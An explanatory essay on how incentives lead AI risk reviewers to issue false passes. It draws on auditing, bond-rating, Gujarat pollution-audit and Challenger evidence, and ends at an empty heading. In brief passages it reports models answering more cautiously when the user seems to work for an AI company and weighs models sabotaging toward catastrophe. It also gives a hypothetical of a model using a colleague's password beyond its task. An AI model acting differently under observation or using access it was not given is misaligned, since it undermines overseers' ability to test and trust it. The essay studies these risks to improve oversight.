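# How incentives lead reviewers to miss AI risks that are masked or reframed, and how to guard against it

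## What AI risk reviewers do and how a risk escapes them

An AI risk reviewer checks whether a developer, the company that built an AI system, has found the system's risks and reduced them enough. The reviewer may be an employee of the developer, an outside organisation or a government body. Most reviews concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control over the system. The public depends on these reviews because outsiders see little of developers' internal work. Scripps News noted in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the companies themselves have supplied most of the details about the technology and its risks.

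Many reviewers have a conflict of interest, meaning a stake, job, fee or relationship that gives them a reason to prefer one finding, usually that the developer has dealt with every risk.

### Who the reviewers are

The developer's own safety staff do most of the work. They test the model, build the safeguards and write the risk report, in which they argue how large the risks from the developer's systems are. In an early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's Claude models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. Two internal reviewers examined the report, an outside organisation examined it separately, and Anthropic published both reviews with it.

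The outside organisation was METR, a California nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). METR publishes evaluation reports on what individual models can do. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists these reports, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR also reviews developers' own risk reports, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed several companies at once. It accepts no payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models and free usage. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, is best known for testing whether models deceive their users and developers.

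Other kinds of firm could do some of this. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) considers accounting, consulting, security and law firms as candidates. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio alongside METR. METR's staff now include embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers working temporarily inside the developer with access to its internal systems.

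Governments have their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models, some before release, and publishes part of what it finds. The European AI Office oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose models.

Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that no agreed standard sets out what any of these reviewers must do. The word "review" therefore covers very different amounts of work. For example, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes used only the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". For the section on automated research, METR also received a large amount of other non-public data.

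### From test results to a release decision

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to release it. The developer will probably have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with such a framework in May 2025. Each framework contains thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must act.

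The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says the usual process has two stages. Staff first test the model's capabilities. For biological weapons, they might ask it about wet-lab protocols, the practical steps of laboratory work, because experts regard those steps as the bottleneck to making a weapon. If the model crosses the capability threshold, the developer moves to the second stage, which is to add safeguards, test whether they hold, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

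For some years developers seldom needed the second stage. A model that failed a biology quiz could hardly help build a weapon, so a low score was reason enough to release it. That argument was already weakening in January 2025, when Transformer published *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on a test of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against roughly 79% for human experts with internet access. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards and monitoring would stop anyone from using it. This is harder to check than a quiz score and depends much more on judgement.

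The risk report gathers the test results and the argument. A safety case does a similar job in a stricter form, as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An outside reviewer may then re-run some of the tests or check whether they measure what they are meant to measure. For example, a test of general microbiology may reveal little about the ability to make a pathogen. The reviewer may also trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults that reviewers find in this reasoning, including treating missing evidence of danger as evidence of safety, and citing favourable results while dismissing the others. Instead of checking the developer's work in these ways, the reviewer can attack the model independently with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks.

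The developer's management then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait. A critical review doesn't have to cause a delay, because one of the options Homewood and colleagues list for a company that has broken its own framework is to carry on regardless. They also distinguish compliance reviews, which establish whether the developer followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which establish whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. A developer can do well on compliance even if its framework is too weak.

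The order is often looser than this. Anthropic's August report covered February to July 2026, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15, almost four months earlier, had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

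### Masked risks, reframed risks and the false pass

A masked risk is a real risk whose evidence someone has withheld, buried or never collected. Suppose a developer runs a chemistry test ten times, and in two runs the model corrects a faulty recipe for a nerve agent. The risk report gives only the average score, which is low, and the reviewer never sees the two transcripts.

A reframed risk is visible, but it is described in a way that puts it outside the test or below the threshold. For example, a model given a routine programming task might find a colleague's password and use it to finish sooner. The developer's staff might record the episode in full, but as "excessive helpfulness". If the framework has a threshold for unauthorised access but none for helpfulness, nobody applies the threshold. Unlike the reviewer of a masked risk, who lacks a fact, the reviewer of a reframed risk has every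 fact and still passes the system, so more access does not prevent reframing.

Either can end in a false pass, which is a finding that the developer has met a requirement or dealt with a risk when it has not. The opposite error is a false alarm, where the reviewer reports a failure or an open risk that does not exist. Reviewers can always reduce one error by committing more of the other (a reviewer who fails every system will never issue a false pass), so a low count of either proves little by itself. False alarms also do harm, because they hold up useful products and teach developers to ignore reviewers. But a developer has every reason to contest a false alarm, whereas the people best placed to discover a false pass are pleased with it. A false pass may also leave outsiders worse off than no review would, because it gives them what Homewood and colleagues call a false sense of security.

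A false pass can last a long time. According to the blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous material. The company then raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Any assurance that relied on those filters during the gap was probably a false pass, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

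### Three causes of a false pass

Ordinary mistakes produce both false alarms and false passes, but incentives push errors in one direction. They can lead a reviewer to lie, someone else to deceive the reviewer, or the reviewer to sincerely believe the convenient conclusion.

Lying does happen. The company Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and US regulators found that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had conspired to hide the accurate figures from the public. Penalties and criminal law exist for such cases.

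A developer may also mislead an honest reviewer. Reviewers who work only from the developer's report, as Jurkovic and colleagues did, would have little chance of catching deliberate deception. The AI system itself can also behave differently during a test. Krywko describes how the research group Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The remedy for deception is verification through more access, independent tests and interviews with staff.

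Penalties and access do little about reviewers who are sincere but engage in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence, often without noticing, so that it supports the conclusion one wants. People look for reasons to accept claims they hope are true and to reject claims they hope are false, and they feel they are being careful in both cases. When a test result is alarming, such a reviewer reasonably asks whether the test was faulty, but does not ask this about reassuring results.

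The fullest account of how this works on professional reviewers comes from accounting. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) wrote *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* after the collapse of the energy company Enron, another client of Arthur Andersen. They thought unconscious bias was probably far more common among auditors than deliberate corruption, whereas economists had tended to model an auditor as choosing between an honest audit and collusion with the client. In the process they called "moral seduction", pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually, and most professionals never notice.

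They explain the gradual part with an auditor who approves an accounting practice at the limit of what the rules permit. The next year, the client goes slightly past that limit. Objecting would mean admitting that the earlier approval was doubtful, so the auditor lets it pass. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will correct it before the next audit, and by the fourth the two are covering it up together. The auditor never decided to be corrupt. A reviewer who accepted a borderline argument in one risk report could slide in much the same way when a slightly weaker version of it appears in the next.

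The timing of consequences also encourages auditors to go along with their clients. An auditor who objects faces immediate and certain losses, including an unhappy client, lost income and friction with people they see every day, while going along carries only a chance of disgrace later. Moore and colleagues point to research showing that people choosing between a sure loss and a gamble on a larger one tend to take the gamble. Making reviewers answerable to somebody does not always help. People who must justify themselves to an audience whose wishes they know drift towards those wishes and collect reasons for doing so. They become more self-critical when they respect the audience and cannot guess what it wants to hear.

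The 2006 article presents a theory and reviews earlier research, and its case for unconscious bias needs evidence that people favour a side even when doing so loses them money. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, provided some. They assigned 112 paid volunteers to be the buyer or the seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them, and gave everyone the same information. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value and could earn a bonus for coming close to the value set by a panel of experts, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring their side, did so. The volunteers said that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much, so "unaware" is slightly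 too strong a word.

Moore and colleagues conceded that they had only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers the quality of audits. One critic, Nelson, wanted more data before anyone reformed the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier. Applying the theory to AI reviewers is also an inference. It seems a fair one, because bias affects how people judge ambiguous evidence, and AI reviewers have no settled standards to reduce the ambiguity.

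If the theory is even roughly right, a reviewer's sincerity is poor evidence that the review is sound. At hearings in 2000, US securities regulators looked for an email or memo that would prove an auditor's intent to deceive, and lobbyists for the profession answered that nobody could point to a single tainted audit. A reviewer who believes the convenient conclusion writes no such memo. Safeguards against this cause have to change the conditions under which people review, and those conditions differ from one step of a review to the next:

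1. Someone chooses the outside reviewer and decides who pays.
2. Managers inside the developer set deadlines, and decide whether staff must prove danger to stop a release or prove safety to allow it.
3. Staff give each known danger a label, which determines the test that applies to it.
4. The developer fixes the threshold, and sometimes moves it.
5. The reviewer checks the list of risks for omissions.
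6. The reviewer weighs the test results and the words in which the developer presents them.
7. The reviewer presses for any access or time still lacking, and publishes what the agreement with the developer allows.

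## Who chooses and pays the outside reviewer

Companies usually choose their own outside reviewers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no market for outside audits in which anyone else did the hiring. AI developers mostly follow the same pattern. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer.

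A developer that picks its own reviewer can get a lenient review without corrupting anyone. Suppose five qualified reviewers would honestly disagree about a model, and four of them would say its safeguards are too weak. If the developer roughly knows their views, perhaps from their earlier reports, it can hire the fifth. That reviewer then writes what they believe, and the public learns that an independent expert has approved the model.

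Fees add to the problem. A paid reviewer wants more work from the same developer, or from others who have heard how the last review went, and a reputation for leniency helps win it. Price competition also does harm because cheaper reviews usually include less testing. Reviewers who charge nothing still need the developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records, and they may fear that a harsh report will end that access. Some of their staff may also hope to work for the developer one day.

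### Who hired the expert

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, isolated the effect of working for one side. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read the same four offenders' files and score how dangerous each offender was. They led some experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them and the others that the defence had. On average, the supposed prosecution experts gave the same offenders higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts if the scores follow a bell curve.

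The experts used two scoring instruments, and the gap was larger on the Psychopathy Checklist, which leaves more to judgement. Its scorers rate traits such as lack of remorse, while scorers using the Static-99R mostly record facts such as the offender's age and past convictions. A reviewer who has to decide whether AI safeguards are "adequate" is more like a scorer using the Psychopathy Checklist.

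These experts were professionals using the tools of their trade, so their result is harder to dismiss than Moore's, which came from paid volunteers valuing a company. But no group of experts worked for a neutral party, so we can't tell from the experiment whether one side's judgments shifted or both sides' did. The experts also thought they were working on a legal case, where the other side can call its own expert. A developer's reviewer usually faces no opposing expert.

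### When bond issuers began to pay

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) studied a rating agency that changed who paid it. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Until 1974, the agency Standard & Poor's charged investors, who want to know about bad bonds. It then began charging the companies that issue the bonds, which want high ratings. Its rival Moody's already charged issuers, so the researchers could use Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark.

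While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's on average. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only where the agency had more to gain from higher ratings, which was with issuers likely to pay larger fees and with bonds of lower credit quality.

Nobody assigned this change at random, and higher ratings aren't necessarily worse, since Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before. But correcting that would probably have raised ratings across the board. Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found a wider gap between their ratings where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the surveillance team judged complex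 debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team did, and that the size of the difference predicted later downgrades.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant of the type studied hires and pays a certified private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water emissions, and reports to the state regulator.

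Regulators, auditors and plant owners all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements.

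Working with the regulator, the researchers included all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a reformed audit for 2009 and 2010, and left 240 under the old one. The reform made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool and nothing from the plant.
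- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Such a second, independent measurement is a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

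Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler chimney, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. A plant that narrowly complies attracts little attention, and an auditor spends less by inventing a reading than by taking one.

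Across all pollutants, audits under the old system showed 29 percentage points more compliance than the back-checks did. The reform cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%, mainly by changing how auditors behaved rather than by attracting more honest ones. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution where the reform applied.

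Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard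 deviations.

Because the reform was tested as a package, the experiment can't show which part produced the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. Without back-checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay and reported as before, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still have brought them business. There is some weaker evidence for two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately even at plants outside the reform.

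Some false reporting continued in the reformed group, where auditors put 39% of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Under either system, about three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, and there are signs that very dirty plants were among them. Choosing auditors at random doesn't stop a company from avoiding review altogether. The experiment also lasted only two years, so the colleges had little time to start colluding with the auditors.

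### What a pass was worth

The particulate figures show how little an ordinary audit told the regulator. Take 100 plants under the old system. Going by the back-checks, 59 break the limit and 41 don't. The auditors fail 7 plants. Assume, in the auditors' favour, that all 7 really are violators. The remaining 93 plants pass, and they consist of 52 violators and 41 clean plants. The probability that a plant with a pass is breaking the limit is then

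(59 − 7) / (100 − 7) = 52 / 93 ≈ 56%.

Before the audit, the probability of a violation was 59%, so a pass lowered it by three percentage points. If the auditors failed some clean plants by mistake, the result is even worse, because each mistake means one more violator among the 93 passes. The calculation assumes that the back-check showed each plant's true status at the time of the audit, but emissions vary and the two measurements were usually some days apart.

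A pass is informative when violators fail much more often than clean plants do. Here, 88% of violators passed, as did every clean plant, so a pass did little to distinguish them. The reform made a pass more informative. Duflo and colleagues' estimates for all pollutants imply that a pass lowered the probability that a reading was over the limit from about 44% to 34% under the old system, and from about 39% to 8% under the reformed one.

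Nobody can do this calculation for AI reviews yet, because there is no independent count of how often reviewers passed a system that had a serious risk. Without one, a long record of passes could mean that the systems were safe or that the reviewers would have passed almost anything.

### Who pays AI reviewers

METR charges no fees, so it relies mainly on donations. It doesn't accept donations from AI companies, or donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control.

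METR describes the free usage it gets from developers as "significant". It relies on this usage for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and without it would have to pay for usage or do less of this work.

Developers can probably influence reviewers more through access than through free usage. Anyone can test a model that is already public, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that were done without any company's involvement. But a reviewer needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model or internal records, and the developer can refuse next time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that both sides agree on access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't narrow them once evaluators start following up a worrying finding. This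 protects the current review but does little for a reviewer who worries about not being invited back.

Donors may have interests of their own. Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026) maps the links between AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that evaluate AI or support such work. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. One of his examples is the head of Guidelight, an AI standards organisation, who previously advised OpenAI and then worked at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds also support the AI evaluator METR.

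Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators relied on money from an oil-funded charity. He expects defenders to answer that some donors have given their shares to charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He objects to the structure, whatever the intentions of the people in it, and questions whether the public can trust it.

The map shows connections, but he doesn't identify a case where a donor changed a finding. A donor who owns shares in a developer is also much further removed from the review than a factory owner who chooses an auditor. To influence the result, the donor would have to know about the review, care how it affected their shares, and be willing to use a grant as pressure. It is more plausible that an evaluator with a handful of large donors could drift towards their known wishes without anyone applying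 pressure, as Moore and colleagues described.

### AEF-1 and its critic

People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to its standard on independence, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The first version dates from December 2025 and includes a checklist for evaluators. Under section 2.2, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Under section 2.4, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator and any staff on the evaluation who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor.

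The organisations that follow the standard helped to write it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among its authors. All three signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories. The letter gives their affiliations as Transluce, METR and SecureBio, and cites all three organisations as early adopters of AEF-1.

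Bak-Coleman was not persuaded. The most convincing of his criticisms in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) concerns the word "simultaneously". Someone who left the developer last month, just finished a consulting job there or holds an offer from it can truthfully say that they do not work there. He contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which requires authors to consider interests from the previous 48 months.

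Bak-Coleman also gives two examples. One evaluator was talking to Anthropic about a job during METR's November 2026 assessment of the company, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but that report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent job. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the first example is METR's own disclosure, so METR did tell its readers about the job talks, even though the checklist question didn't bring them out.

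Another criticism, from Bak-Coleman, is that Section 2.2 rules out control by the developer under review but doesn't expressly rule out control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in the company Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue as an assessor. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

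He also objects that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. To show how such problems can combine, he invents an evaluator, Andy, who co-founded an AI company and gave his shares to his sister when he left. Their father, an investor in the company, also funds Andy's new evaluation organisation. During the review, Andy's sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he passes the system. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in the checklist would catch any of this.

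The standard is a little stronger than the example suggests. The general duty in section 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts could reasonably cover a job offer, and the title refers only to minimum conditions. Under METR's own policy, which is also broader, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". But a general duty depends on evaluators recognising their own conflicts, and people are bad at this, as Moore's volunteers showed. An evaluator who feels sure that a job offer makes no difference may not think it relevant. A specific question about job talks, recent employers and donors' holdings would make such omissions less likely and would be very easy to add.

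Even with better questions, outsiders would struggle to check the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used the AEF-1 standard to study twelve evaluation projects. The contracts were confidential, so its judgments of independence were based only on outward signs. The standard also fitted some of the projects poorly.

### Reasons to find too much risk

Reviewers can also have reasons to exaggerate the risks. Many people who fund AI evaluators presumably do so because they think AI is dangerous. METR states that humanity could lose control of AI systems and that the world needs early warnings, and an evaluator that kept reporting that all was well might find it harder to raise money. Bak-Coleman, who considers it a crank claim that AI is about to destroy humanity, traces much of the evaluators' funding to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it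 does the most good. The movement's charities have put a lot of money into preventing human extinction. The same donors could therefore be suspected both of protecting their investments and of spreading alarm.

Research outside AI gives this worry some support. Murrie's experts rated offenders as more dangerous when they thought the prosecution had hired them, so bias favours whichever side does the hiring. A reviewer backed by a developer's competitor could gain from failing the developer. Auditors may even use the threat of a bad report to demand money. Duflo and colleagues note that assigning auditors to plants at a fixed price also stopped this practice.

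It is unclear how much this affects AI reviews. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July 2026 models had been low, which would be surprising if METR needed every report to be frightening, but this is a single case. Evaluators also depend on developers for access, which gives them a reason to understate risks. The two pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator might exaggerate a distant danger that its donors care about while playing down a fault that would embarrass the developer this month.

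Paying reviewers for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would discourage both errors. If nobody can measure accuracy, a developer can at least bring in reviewers who disagree. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each company to embed several organisations with different viewpoints, and to let them publish where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

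Random assignment, pooled fees and back-checks have the strongest support, but only when used together. For AI, a public body might keep a list of qualified reviewers, draw one at random for each developer, and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute a fixed amount. Nobody has tested a fund financed by the companies under review, even in Gujarat, where the researchers raised the money themselves. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

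Random assignment offers less protection with a small number of AI reviewers than it did with dozens of audit firms. If only three organisations can do a review, each will soon be assigned to the same developer again. A new reviewer also has to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when this takes a lot of work, as when a financial auditor has to get to know a client's books. Whoever runs the fund must also be independent of the developers, or the developers will put pressure on the fund instead.

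The AI Evaluator Forum calls for funding mechanisms that would leave evaluators confident of their income after an unflattering report, but it doesn't settle on one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes the German TÜV as its model. These inspection bodies grew out of associations that checked steam boilers in the nineteenth century, and the plan argues that AI needs similar trusted institutions before its first disaster. The TÜV show that such institutions can last, but their history doesn't show whether pooled fees work. Statutory audits and insurers could also take some of the choice of reviewer away from developers.

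Back-checks would suit the repeatable parts of an AI review. A second team could re-run a random fifth of the tests for dangerous capabilities, or regrade a sample of transcripts without seeing the first grades. It couldn't check the overall conclusion the way an inspector can check a chimney, by taking another reading within days, because no instrument measures the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe.

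Simpler changes to payment solve less of the problem. In 2008 New York's attorney general agreed with the credit rating agencies that issuers would pay for ratings up front. An issuer that has already paid can't withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it can still take its next bond to another agency.

The case for rotation, or replacing the reviewer every few years, is mostly theoretical. A newcomer has no earlier approvals to defend, so rotation might interrupt the gradual slide that Moore and colleagues described. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of it before the audit reforms of 2002, but the reforms did not include it. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same plant when they were reporting that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate standard, although 59% did. Under those rules, a plant that lost its auditor chose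 the next one.

A cooling-off period would deal more directly with job offers. It would bar reviewers from joining the developer for a year or two after a review, or from reviewing a company they had recently left. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the rating studies tested this, and it would shrink an already small pool of specialists. A milder option is to limit what people with a conflict of interest may do. According to Bak-Coleman, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let such experts discuss a medical guideline but not vote on recommendations their ties affect.

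Disclosure is cheaper than any of these, and AEF-1 relies on it heavily, but it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of the jars. Advisers who earned more when the students' estimates were accurate suggested about $16.50 on average, while those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20. When the researchers told the students that their advisers earned more for high estimates, the advisers suggested about $24.

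The estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little, and they were less accurate than those who hadn't known. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate because they had given fair warning, or may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

The students guessing at coins had no professional reputation to protect and would not meet the same partner again, so the effect may be weaker among AI reviewers. Disclosure also does more good when somebody can act on it, for example by replacing the reviewer or ordering a second review, which ordinary readers can't do. If they learn that a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, they can trust the assessment less, but they can't tell by how much.

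## Deadlines, careers and the burden of proof inside the company

Rules about hiring outside reviewers don't cover the developer's own safety staff. These employees depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, and often own shares that gain value when a product succeeds. They also work every day with the people who built the model.

Suppose a tester finds on Thursday that a model due for release on Monday sometimes helps with a dangerous request. She isn't sure the result is real, and finding out would take three weeks. If she asks for the delay and the result is a fluke, everyone will know she delayed the release by three weeks for nothing. If the danger is real, the delay prevents the harm, so nobody can point to it as proof that she was right. If she says nothing, the model will probably be fine. Even a tester who cares a great deal about safety can find it hard to speak up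 in this position.

Shares can also keep people quiet after they leave. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused in 2024 to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

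### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) questioned the people who had argued about those seals the night before the launch.

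That afternoon, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C). Cold rubber is harder and seals more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier launch the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past some of them. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

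George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule. Thiokol's case was also weakened by the fact that soot had got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so cold could not be the whole explanation. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he didn't have the data to do so.

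Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the company rejoined the call, its managers described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching.

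Lund later tried to explain his change of mind to the Commission. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which the engineers could not do. He noticed the reversal only days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, observed that the engineers could never have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of them held even on the fatal flight.

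Some of those involved remembered a more ordinary meeting. Mason said Hardy's remark had made little difference to him, and both he and Lund recalled a calm discussion of the facts. Hardy testified that anyone who wanted to speak could have, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. They may all have been right, because the burden of proof could shift without an order from anyone. A few sceptical questions from an important customer were enough to put the engineers on the defensive.

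The officials with the final say never heard about the argument. Late that night Mulloy phoned one of them, Arnold Aldrich, to warn that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. He did not mention the two-hour discussion he had just had about whether the seals would hold, because he thought his level of management had settled the matter. This omission masked the risk from Aldrich. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the people deciding had known all the facts.

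### How much proof a delay needs

The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive, but before a launch it often is. Let *p* be the probability, on the available evidence, that going ahead leads to a disaster. Let *H* be the cost of the disaster and *D* the cost of waiting. If waiting would remove the danger, then waiting is the better choice whenever

*p* × *H* > *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D* / *H*.

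If a disaster would be a thousand times as bad as a delay, waiting makes sense when the probability of disaster is above 0.1%. A manager who insists on proof of danger is acting as if that probability had to be close to 100%, which would be reasonable only if a delay were about as bad as the disaster.

Demanding proof of safety also fails if people take it literally, because *p* never reaches zero and nothing would ever fly. A workable rule has to state in advance how much evidence of safety is enough and what happens if that evidence isn't ready in time. In the tester's case, the rule could be that an unexplained dangerous result stops the release until someone explains it. She then wouldn't have to prove anything by Monday.

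### Why a known fault came to seem acceptable

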